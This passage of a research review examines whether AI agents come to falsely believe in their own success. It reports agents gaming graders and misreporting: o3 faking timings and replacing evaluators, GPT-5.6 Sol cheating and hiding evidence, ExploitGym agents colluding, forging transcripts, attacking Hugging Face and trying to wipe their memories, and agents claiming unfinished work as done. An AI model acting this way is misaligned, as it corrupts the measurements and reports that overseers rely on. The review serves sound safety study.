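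Self-certainty can also fail quickly as a reward. In Lu and colleagues' run with Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. They propose rewarding a response only if it is more certain than most of the other responses at most points in the range from its most certain tokens to its least certain. In one comparison, accuracy under this method ended 0.7 percentage points below its peak, compared with 7.0 points for Intuitor. The reward still contains no information about correctness, so a wrong answer can still receive it.

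Neither more samples nor a larger model reliably prevents collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, a model trained with 8 samples per question remained stable for a full pass through the data, but with 32 it collapsed within 180 steps. The larger model also collapsed sooner in both model families where they compared sizes. Specialised training seems to help more than size. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable under majority voting, and it still collapsed after about 200 steps under self-certainty.

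He and colleagues attribute the timing to how well a model's confidence matches correctness before training begins. Across seven models, those that lasted longer when rewarded by majority vote also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. A short training run on internal rewards could therefore help developers choose which model to train.

Training on small sets of problems was safer. Over 600 steps, sets of 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while sets of 512 or more consistently did. He et al. also trained a model on 32 problems, nearly all of which had a wrong majority answer at the start. After about 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, much as in the example, yet the model improved on two other sets of competition problems. They suggest that training on a small set changes a model only locally, and they recommend internal rewards for test-time training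 on a narrow task.

They also tried a reward closer to Africa and Ting's self-grade. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and the model earned a reward when its own check accepted the result. Around step 200, the model began to exploit the check and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

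Checking such an expression is much easier than finding one, which helps explain the better result. It can't be the whole explanation, because Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades even on single-digit arithmetic. Their training reinforced the written grade along with the answer, so a model could learn directly to write high grades. If training reinforces only the answers, the model must find answers that pass the check, although changes to shared parameters could still make the check more lenient.

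### Is a false grade a false belief?

When a model gives full marks to its own bad summary, it may still contain an accurate estimate of the summary's quality, in which case the grade is a false report. Alternatively, the estimate may have risen, so that the model has a false belief about its work. The model may also have learned to write a high number without using any estimate.

Africa and Ting's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because the reward depended only on the written grade. A model could easily learn to always write the top grade, which would produce the observed scores without any change in belief. The inflation of 0.55 in the Honest condition is more likely to reflect a real misjudgement, since the model got no reward for misreporting. But the model may have applied a different standard from ROUGE.

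Researchers could look for the missing estimate by showing the model two of its summaries and asking which is better, or by letting it choose between submitting a summary and revising it. A model that gives both summaries full marks but reliably picks the better one has kept some ability to judge them. If it also declines to revise bad summaries when revising them would be worthwhile, a false belief becomes more plausible. Running the same tests on the Honest model would help show whether training had damaged the Selfgrade model's general ability to judge summaries.

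Another approach is to use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. If a probe works as well after self-grading training as before, the model's internal activity still contains that information. This would not show that the model uses the information, so researchers would also need to test its behaviour. Africa and Ting report neither kind of test.

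Rewards based on agreement or confidence involve no written grade, but they raise the same question. In the majority example, the model becomes almost certain to answer A, though it may not be equally confident that A is correct. *Co-rewarding* (2025) offers some evidence that such a gap can occur. After models collapsed under majority voting, they put a wrong but consistent answer in the final-answer box, while the reasoning before it remained largely structured. Their scores on tests of programming and general knowledge were also similar before and after the collapse. This looks more like a trick with the answer format than a change in what the models had learned about mathematics, although the paper offers that only as a possible explanation.

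A case from Lu and colleagues also shows why a model's confidence in its next words is a poor measure of its belief in an answer. When asked for the divisors of 284, a model trained on self-certainty calculated that 284/2 = 142, but left 142 out of its list of divisors, even after repeatedly listing and checking them. Its average self-certainty on this problem was 101.6, up from 93.7 at an earlier stage of training when it performed better overall. Self-certainty measures how sure the model is of each next token, so it can be high even when the model is continuing a mistaken list.

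For the question with answers A, B and C, a researcher could ask the trained model to check A in a new conversation. If the model rejected A, training would have changed what it reports more than what it can recognise as true. If it accepted A and also relied on A when solving related problems, false reporting alone would not explain its behaviour.

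## Do current language models tamper with their graders, and do they believe the result?

When a language model works as an agent, writing code or carrying out a long task, a test program or another model usually scores its work. Evaluators have repeatedly caught such agents interfering with the grader, and these cases give better evidence about what an agent believes than a grade it gives itself. Current models reason before they act in a written chain of thought, which researchers can often read. If an agent correctly writes there that the task is not done while it arranges a passing score, it has corrupted its measure of success but kept a true belief about the task.

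In the 2024 experiment mentioned earlier, language models rarely rewrote their own reward function. A year later, models were interfering with graders in tests whose designers had tried to rule out cheating.

### What o3 altered and what it knew

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, describes models tampering with their graders in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most of the report's examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. It returned the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and disabled part of the timing, so its program seemed to take almost no time. In another, it changed the comparison between its answer and the correct one so that they always matched. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with one that passed everything.

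The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of harder AI research problems. Across all of RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider bypassing it. The HCAST figure is probably too low, since METR relied on another model to flag suspicious runs before people reviewed them.

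When METR then asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. An answer given afterwards shows only that the model can recognise the cheat, not that it did so while planning. But OpenAI also let METR examine a small sample of o3's chains of thought, where the reasoning about cheating closely resembled what the model wrote in its output. In the clearest cases, then, o3 did not falsely believe that it had done the work.

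Other cases are less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions fit the user's intention. On one, it often wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, although nobody had given it any answers. Its world model was wrong about what it could find, which is different from believing that it had solved the problems. On a task that allowed only certain operations, METR could not tell whether models broke the rule to score higher or had forgotten it.

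Misunderstood instructions explain little of the behaviour. METR added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 may have recognised this.

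### From one hack to wider misconduct

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned reward hacking during real training on coding tasks became misaligned in many other ways. Standard safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but not in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could therefore wrongly think the problem was solved.

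This result is more about the model's conduct than its beliefs, since a model can be misaligned in this way without believing that it really passed the tests it hacked. But the result does make a model's reports of its beliefs harder to trust, because a model that misbehaves broadly may also answer questions about its own work dishonestly.

### A measurement that depends on the cheating

By 2026, models were cheating often enough to interfere with measurements of their capabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR writes that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks", in a passage quoted by the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

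In June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. The model's detected rate of cheating was the highest METR had found in any public model with the same test software, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those runs:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
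|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measure of ability.

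METR's definition of cheating is broader than tampering with a grader. It includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. Both gave the model information it was not supposed to have, but the grader could still have compared the final answer with the right one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses the word "cheating", and adds that it does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive.

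METR does not report asking GPT-5.6 Sol a question like the one it put to o3. It does report that the model concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence. Concealment suggests accurate belief, because an agent that thought it had done the work properly would have nothing to hide. But METR does not say that the concealment happened in the same runs as the cheating, so the inference is weaker than for o3. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

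### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

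The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of hidden data, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets unintentionally cannot be attacked that way. Agents given an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later joined the attack.

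Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the software. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and passed. They held back because the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI had not set up any such check.

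The agents therefore spent days on a problem that did not exist. They tried to swap the target software for an easier version, alter their transcripts and tamper with the grading. This led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other runs, and METR judges that this mattered more to them than finding legitimate solutions. Agents falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases METR found were small trials. Whenever METR saw an agent reason about altering its transcript, the agent aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

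Many of these agents were highly confident, and often correct, that their task was impossible. An agent would need to forge a record of legitimate success only if it knew that it had not achieved one. The agents also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They were wrong about the grader, and this false belief in their world model shaped almost everything they did, even though their belief about their own success remained true.

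Some agents tried to cause a reset that would have deleted the recent part of their own transcripts, including the point where they had improperly seen a flag, and returned their memory to an earlier state. An agent that succeeded would have forgotten seeing the flag as well as hidden the evidence from the scorer, and might then have continued in good faith. METR saw no sign that any agent succeeded during the period it studied.

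Some details may be unreliable because the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and could in principle have lied. About 95% of the attacking agents were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for release, so their behaviour may not be typical of the models people use.

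### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also falsely report success without tampering with the grader. An airline's customer-service agent might write that it has changed a booking and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measures it in 9,876 published test runs of eight models on customer-service tasks. A program checked the final state of the database in each run, so the agent's closing message could be compared with what had happened.

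Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example by auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report what their review had covered. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in what the agent read. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

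The published rates have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly:

| Task | Runs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service | Failed runs | 45% reported as successes |
| Retail service | Failed runs | 47% reported as successes |
| Telecom support | Failed runs | 3% reported as successes |
| Personal apps, older models | Failed runs with an explicit verdict | 75.8% reported as successes |
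| File review | Runs that missed a file | 52.8% claimed full coverage; another 27.5% did not mention the gap |

As a share of all runs, false success is much less frequent in customer service than in file review. Advani counted 616 cases, about 6% of the 9,876 runs, whereas 36% of all file reviews contained an explicit false claim of coverage. Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general. The figure for personal apps comes from models such as GPT-4o, and only from agent designs that sometimes admitted failure.

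The false claims hid real omissions. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

### Did these agents know?

The evidence that an agent has not opened a file is in its own record of its actions. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define an overclaim by that record and infer nothing about intent. The agent had access to the record but may not have consulted it when writing its report.

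In that study, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the claims came from slightly generous estimates of coverage, they should be much more common among agents that had read nearly everything. Many agents seem instead to have written the sentence that usually ends a review, without estimating anything. The claim would then be false, but neither a lie nor a considered belief.

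The chain of thought helps less here than it did with o3. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data, reporting 79% of its failures as successes. In its reasoning, it argued that the task was complete instead of checking whether it was. An agent that persuades itself like this may well believe its conclusion, as far as the word applies, but it could also be justifying a report it was going to make anyway.

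A model's internal activity can also provide evidence. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a probe to tell false completion reports from honest ones in three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The agents were given tasks with obstacles, such as a missing file, that an honest report would mention. The probe used the model's internal state at several steps and did better than a language model that judged the runs from outside. Its estimate of risk could also rise before the agent had written its report.

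So something inside the model differs between the two kinds of run, sometimes early on, but it need not be a belief that the task has failed. All the false reports came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, while many of the honest ones came from tasks that worked normally, so the probe may partly have detected a missing file or a failed tool. Xu and colleagues describe the false reports as a mismatch with the record, not as evidence of intentional deception. When their system detected a high risk and told the agent to review what it had done, false reports fell by 40.6% on average, so some of these agents could evidently use the evidence once directed to it.

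Delegation makes honest error more likely. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are further copies of a model working on their own. The agents opened more files this way, but they did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete, depending on the model. Because the main agent relies on what its subagents tell it, it can sincerely repeat a false claim. In documentation that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

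### Notes as a self-model outside the model

An agent can deceive itself in the same way over time. Its context is the text it can draw on at the next step, including everything it has read and done in the session. Long tasks outgrow the context, so developers have agents write notes to a file, clear the rest and continue from the notes. The notes record what the agent has finished, what it has checked and what remains to be done. They serve as a self-model stored outside the language model, and the agent treats anything false in them as true when it continues.

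In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), experimenters altered such notes in runs that had otherwise succeeded. When they changed the progress entry just after the agent had recorded its plan, the agent followed the false plan to the end without objection. When they changed an established fact several steps later, the agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context. When they changed a fact that the agent had written down before clearing its context, it never recovered. This pattern arises because the agent cannot tell a false note from a true one once the original evidence is gone. The paper gives no rates for these outcomes.

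*MemDoctor* (2026) measures a similar process in one model with 30 billion parameters. Experimenters distorted values in the agent's memory and tracked them through a dialogue. The distortions raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of those wrong answers cited the distorted record. By the end, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The agent did not override its records because its own judgement on these questions depended on them.

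False notes are hard to filter out because they can pass every ordinary test as well as true ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) gives the example of a memory that Alice graduated in 2015 when the date in the conversation was 2012. The wrong date is as relevant, new and recent as the right one, so a system that selects notes by those criteria will keep it, and a better search will find it more reliably. The error can then damage every later step that retrieves it.

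In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly retrieved some records from a store, used them to answer a question and added its answer to the store. After the start, the agent wrote every false record itself, in good faith, yet the share of false records reached 0.99. The set-up is much simpler than a working agent's notes, but it shows that a store can become almost entirely false without an attacker or any wish to deceive.

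Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that an agent works through 20 stages, clears its context after each, and wrongly marks a stage as finished 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one note is false by the end is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Each false note removes the agent's reason to return to that stage, so it has no chance to discover the error unless a later stage depends on the missing work.

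An agent could thus go from knowing deception to false belief without any self-deception within a single mind. It could knowingly tamper with a test and record that all tests pass. After clearing its context, it would read the note and believe it. An engineer searching for a record of the failure would find one only in the first session. So far, this is an inference from experiments on altered or mistaken notes, most of which concerned facts about the world rather than the agent's own progress.

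Notes from earlier sessions can also lead an agent to tamper with its grader. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested agents with notes they had written after harmless sessions. On a fraud check that contained a bug, the agent rewrote a correct test so that it no longer exposed the bug when given any of the six notes by Claude Sonnet 5. Without notes, the agent did not change the test's expected values in any of 12 sessions. In a similar task, an agent rewrote the correct test even though it had noted the bug. Its belief about the code was still true, but the notes had changed what it considered acceptable.

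### Reward-seeking, habit or honest error?

The agents in the ExploitGym test look like the best evidence that models seek reward. They withheld working flags because they believed the scorer would reject them. They acted on their belief about the grader even where that belief was wrong, which a fixed habit of submitting anything that passes for an answer would not explain. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of dependence directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. According to Smyth and colleagues, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can make models increasingly sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

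Other facts about the same agents fit the explanation badly. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the result would help the others. An agent that wanted only its own score would not have taken part. METR attributes this to a general inclination to help their "peers", and one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Most of the agents that began the cheating also had an impossible task, and so no real alternative. Their behaviour therefore cannot show whether they would have preferred a passing score to a completed task, the choice that matters for Turner's claim that training does not generally make agents want reward.

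The o3 results come closer to that choice, because an honest attempt was possible. But o3 cheated at a rate of 0.7% across many tasks and 100% on one, which suggests a tendency that particular settings bring out more than a goal the model pursues everywhere. METR also points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so whatever led it to cheat came from its training.

Training could produce the habit in two ways, which Smyth and colleagues describe for false claims of completion. First, a grader that sees only a convincing summary may reward it whether or not the model did the work. The model then learns to satisfy the grader, which is specification gaming. Second, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, so the grader never made a mistake. Such training doesn't teach the model whether to aim at completing tasks or at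 reporting completion, and the difference appears only when a later task is long or tedious.

Some direct evidence supports the first account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's explanation for why o3 misreported what it had done is that graders gave reward to attempts that looked successful. Advani found that language models are poor judges of false success because they take confident closing words as a sign of completion. No combination of judge and instructions scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If such a judge supplied the reward in training, agents would learn to sound finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that models may have learned to seek apparent success in training environments that structurally reward it, and that the tendency then carries over to real use.

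It is less clear when to expect the habit. Smyth and colleagues expect more false claims on harder tasks, because the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not. They cite METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks. Advani, however, found that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. Cheating and false success may well have different causes, since finding a way around a scorer takes effort and stopping early does not.

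Honest error is still a plausible explanation for the agents that stopped early. The false-success rate was only 3% in telecom support, the one kind of customer service where the simulated user could check whether the repair had worked. Such a check would correct a sincerely mistaken agent but would also deter a bluffing one, so the low rate does not favour either explanation. Advani also warns that one such setting cannot establish that the checking caused the difference.

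A better test would separately vary what the agent believes about its grader and how easily it can see the state of its own work. An agent that seeks reward should make fewer false claims when it learns that the grader will check them. An agent that is honestly mistaken should make fewer when it can easily see that the work is unfinished, whatever it believes about the grader. If the false claims are a habit, they might persist under both changes.

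## When does a false belief in success pay?

An agent that tampers with its grader but knows it hasn't succeeded can still use that knowledge to plan, while one that falsely believes it has succeeded may stop work early or leave a fault unrepaired. The false belief doesn't help the designer, and it raises the agent's success signal overall only if it adds more to the signal than the resulting mistakes take away. The agent's planning or training must also be able to produce the belief.

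Several conditions shift this balance. A few follow from proofs in simple models, some have support from experiments, mostly on people, and the best-known one is supported only by argument.

### A strong planner and a weak judge

The best-known condition is that the part of the agent that chooses actions is much stronger than the part that forms beliefs. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general problem and calls a design robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being similarly powerful. Its example is a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

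The cleaning robot's planner and mapping software could fail in the same way. Suppose 50 of the floor's 100 tiles are clean, and the planner shows the mapping software ten tiles. The software starts by treating every number of clean tiles from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If the planner picks tiles at random, the software's estimate averages 50. If the planner has learned which tiles are clean, it can show ten clean ones, and software that treats them as a random sample will estimate that 92.5 tiles are clean. The planner's list of clean tiles is still accurate, so an engineer could find a record of the failure there, but not in the mapping software, which is the part meant to have accurate beliefs.

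One commenter on Garrabrant's post, adamShimi, doubts that the parts of a system will usually differ much in power, especially if they learn by the same method. Demski and Garrabrant mention generative adversarial networks as a case where the parts can differ much in power. In these, one network produces fake images and another, trained alongside it, learns to tell them from real ones. Training can fail if either network gets too strong, because no useful training signal remains.

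In the thread on *robustness to scale*, another reader argued that developers can often measure or infer relative strength. For example, one more training update is unlikely to make a model much better. Someone replied that in an asymmetric game, a model may improve faster at one side than at the other, and the first reader agreed that these are the interesting cases. Choosing actions and judging their results are different tasks, so an agent that is good at one may not be equally good at the other.

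### Bounded goals and visible actions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Demski and Garrabrant's argument in the comments on its forum version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018). He thought the argument assumed that each part of an agent pursues a long-term goal without limit. A part could instead have limited time, a restricted set of actions, or permission to use only normal strategies. For example, when Shah writes a post, he tries to write a good one without rechecking every word or compressing every sentence.

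Such limits would prevent elaborate schemes, but not some simple ways to mislead a belief-former. For example, showing it ten clean tiles takes no longer than showing it ten random ones and uses the same actions. A rule that allowed only normal strategies would help if it covered how the planner selects evidence, but someone would have to anticipate the need to cover this.

Shah also pointed out that the belief-former in the argument never observes the agent's actions, though seeing them would be the easiest way to tell a delusion box from honest work. He called this a nitpick because parts with different goals could still compete in other ways. But it makes a large difference for the mapping software. If the software accounts for the planner showing ten clean tiles whenever it can, the ten views are evidence only that at least ten tiles are clean. Its estimate is then 55, close to the true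 50.

To make this correction, the software needs the planner's rule for choosing tiles, not just a list of the tiles it chose, because ten clean tiles could also turn up by chance. The rule may be hard to work out if the planner is much more capable than the software, so this remedy still depends on their relative capability.

### A judge that is too strong

One reader asked how a belief-former could be too strong. Garrabrant replied with the extreme case of a superintelligent belief-former whose goal is to make the agent's map of the world match the world. It might make the map slightly less accurate for a while to trick the parts that use the map into giving it more control, then use that control to make the world more predictable. Such a mapping program might lock the office so that nobody could bring in mud, which would make its forecasts of dirt accurate.

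Garrabrant considers this "pretty unrealistic". Engineers would more plausibly ask for a map that is better than any slightly altered version of itself. He worries that a system that pursues the unlimited goal does just as well on this test at small scales, so a search for systems that form good beliefs might select such a system by accident. But he thinks a system is much more likely to go wrong in a random direction.

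Another commenter gave a more ordinary example of the harm a system could do in pursuit of accuracy. A self-driving car may not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them, but it should not hit one to find out. Apart from the temporary trick in Garrabrant's story, the beliefs of an overly strong belief-former stay true while it does damage. Weakening the planner and strengthening the judge therefore protects against false belief only up to a point.

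### What optimism gains and what it costs

Relative strength affects whether an agent can acquire a false belief, but not whether the belief is worth having. Economists have studied the second question in people. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good things. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today but saves too little, because the same belief affects both feelings and decisions.

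In their two-period investment model, a person's well-being is

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u].

Ê[u] is the utility the person expects given their own beliefs, and E[u] is the average utility they will get under the true probabilities. Both depend on an investment the person chooses based on their beliefs. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that maximize W.

Correct beliefs usually don't do this. If we start from correct beliefs and shift a little probability from a bad outcome to a good one, the first term rises in proportion to the shift. The second term barely changes, because the person was already making the best choice and small departures from it do little harm. Brunnermeier and Parker call this a first-order gain and a second-order loss.

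A toy case, which is only an illustration, shows how the two sides balance. Suppose the cleaning robot overestimates the clean share of the floor by e. The belief itself earns it b × e in extra reward, while the resulting mistakes cost it c × e²/2. Its net gain is

b·e − c·e²/2.

The slope of this expression is b − c·e, so the gain is largest at e = b/c, where it equals b²/(2c). Any overestimate smaller than 2b/c leaves the robot better off by its own measure than an accurate belief would. For b = 0.1:

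| Cost of mistakes, c | Best overestimate, b/c | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The best overestimate shrinks as mistakes become more harmful, but it doesn't reach zero as long as the belief has any benefit. If mistakes do no harm, the best overestimate is as large as the robot can make it. The quadratic penalty assumes that the robot adjusts its behaviour smoothly. If the robot only decides whether to stop or continue, an overestimate does no harm until it is large enough to change the decision.

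Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern in richer models. In one, a person can buy fair insurance against an uncertain income. When the risk is small, the optimal beliefs are optimistic and the person declines the insurance, but when the risk is large, the optimal beliefs are realistic enough for the person to buy it.

The bias can also be large. In an example with many investors, a risky asset has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors put the chance at 82% and buy the asset, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups overestimate their own chance of success, even though they err in opposite directions about the asset.

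A false belief may have drawbacks besides the mistakes it causes. *Testing models of belief bias* (Coutts, 2019) contrasts Brunnermeier and Parker's theory with one by Bracha and Brown, in which distorting reality carries a direct psychological penalty. Such a penalty would limit a false belief even if no decision depended on it. In control as inference, the penalty for departing from the true dynamics is a mathematical counterpart.

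### Do people hold such beliefs?

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 participants. Participants were less accurate at identifying patterns that could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money than at identifying harmless ones, especially with more ambiguous patterns. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this effect only when mental effort could make the patterns less ambiguous. The effect did not appear for monetary gains.

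Other experiments test whether people respond more to good news than to bad news about themselves. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, gave 200 students an IQ test and asked them to estimate their rank in a group of four. The students then received an imperfect signal about their rank and revised their estimates. Half knew they would learn their true rank at the end, and the rest knew they would not. Everyone had a financial incentive to give their best guess.

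The results below compare the students' revisions with those that Bayes' rule required. A value of 1 means that the two moved together one for one, and 0 means that they were unrelated:

| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Students who would not learn their rank | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Students who would learn their rank | 0.53 | 0.65 |

Students who would never learn their rank largely failed to lower their beliefs about it after bad news. Among these students, those who had received good news also rated the IQ test about one point more important, on a seven-point scale, than those who had received bad news. Among students who expected to learn their rank, neither the difference in response to good and bad news nor the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

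In *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023) reanalysed the data and reproduced every result. Controlling for age, sex and subject of study made little difference. But when they excluded students who had made basic errors in revising their beliefs, several of the main estimates were no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample may explain this, since each figure in the table comes from only 50 students. The finding is suggestive, but a larger experiment is needed to test it.

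In a pre-registered experiment, *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* varied how much a task seemed to matter to participants' self-image. The more it mattered, the more optimistically they revised their beliefs. This corresponds to a larger b in the toy case. Participants who received more bad signals also played down the importance of the task.

The evidence as a whole is less consistent. Drobner describes earlier results on beliefs about oneself as "very mixed". *Belief updating* reports that on purely financial questions, people respond equally to good and bad news and revise their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) found the familiar asymmetry even for neutral life events, which gave people nothing to hope for. That would suggest that something in the method produces it. However, Garrett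 and Sharot failed to replicate this in 2023. Both had earlier reported the optimistic asymmetry, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the dispute would be more convincing.

This evidence only partly supports Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. It is stronger for threats and self-image than for money, although their main examples concern investment and saving. They also don't quite predict lopsided revision, because the people in their model start with overly optimistic beliefs and then follow Bayes' rule. Finding that people follow Bayes' rule on financial questions therefore doesn't refute the theory.

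### From people to machines

According to Brunnermeier and Parker, correct beliefs are best if expectations have no value in themselves, because distorting beliefs can then only worsen decisions. This is the condition that matters most for machines. People may not be able to help enjoying a hopeful belief, but in a machine b depends on what the designers reward. If they reward the true state of the floor, and the robot uses its beliefs only to choose actions, then b = 0 and the robot gains nothing from self-deception.

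If training rewards the belief as well, the toy case applies directly. In the earlier mopping example, training minimised (w − 0.3)² − 0.4w, so b is 0.4, c is 2 and the best overestimate is 0.2. Adding this to the true share of 0.3 gives w = 0.5, as before. When a language model's self-assigned grade is its whole reward, no later decision depends on the grade, so c = 0 and only the top of the scale limits the inflation. Llama's grades for its own summaries came close to the top, whether or not it believed them.

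The theory applies less well to an agent that chooses its own beliefs. In Brunnermeier and Parker's account, an unconscious process balances optimism against the true odds, which the person can't work out afterwards. Training could play a similar role in a machine, because it adjusts beliefs according to real results. But an agent that deliberately weighed the benefits and harms of a false belief would need to know the truth. It could then believe the falsehood only if it lost or ignored that knowledge, for example by clearing its memory and keeping a false note.

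Their theory also rules out belief in the impossible. A person can overestimate the chance that their lottery ticket will win, but can't believe they will win without a ticket. This limit doesn't apply to a robot that can write to its own memory.

### Access, correction, ambiguity and time

Even when a false belief would benefit the agent, the agent must be able to influence the belief or the evidence for it, and must discover that it can through planning or exploration. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that narrow outputs can make a component safe. One of the models he worked on could only choose which items to show to a user, and he thought that even a superhuman AI in its place could do little harm. This seems right for many products, but the planner that showed ten clean tiles also only chose what to show. A narrow output is safe only if it doesn't determine the evidence the system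 uses to judge its success.

Late correction helps a false belief survive, but it doesn't always favor a larger overestimate. Suppose overestimating success by e brings a benefit of b × e at every step for n steps, until the robot learns the truth. If the mistake causes a loss of c × e²/2 once, the best overestimate is n × b/c. With b = 0.01 and c = 1, it grows from 0.01 when the robot learns the truth after one step to 0.1 when it learns after ten. If the mistake causes the same loss at every step, n cancels and the best overestimate stays at 0.01. Delay is therefore most dangerous when the damage doesn't grow in the meantime, as when a skipped corner brings the same penalty whenever an inspector finds it.

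Ambiguity leaves more room for a favourable interpretation. Engelmann and colleagues' experiments support this for people. The evidence from self-grading language models is less clear, because the models also performed worst on their most ambiguous task, and poor results from honest work can by themselves make tampering more advantageous, as with the delusion box.

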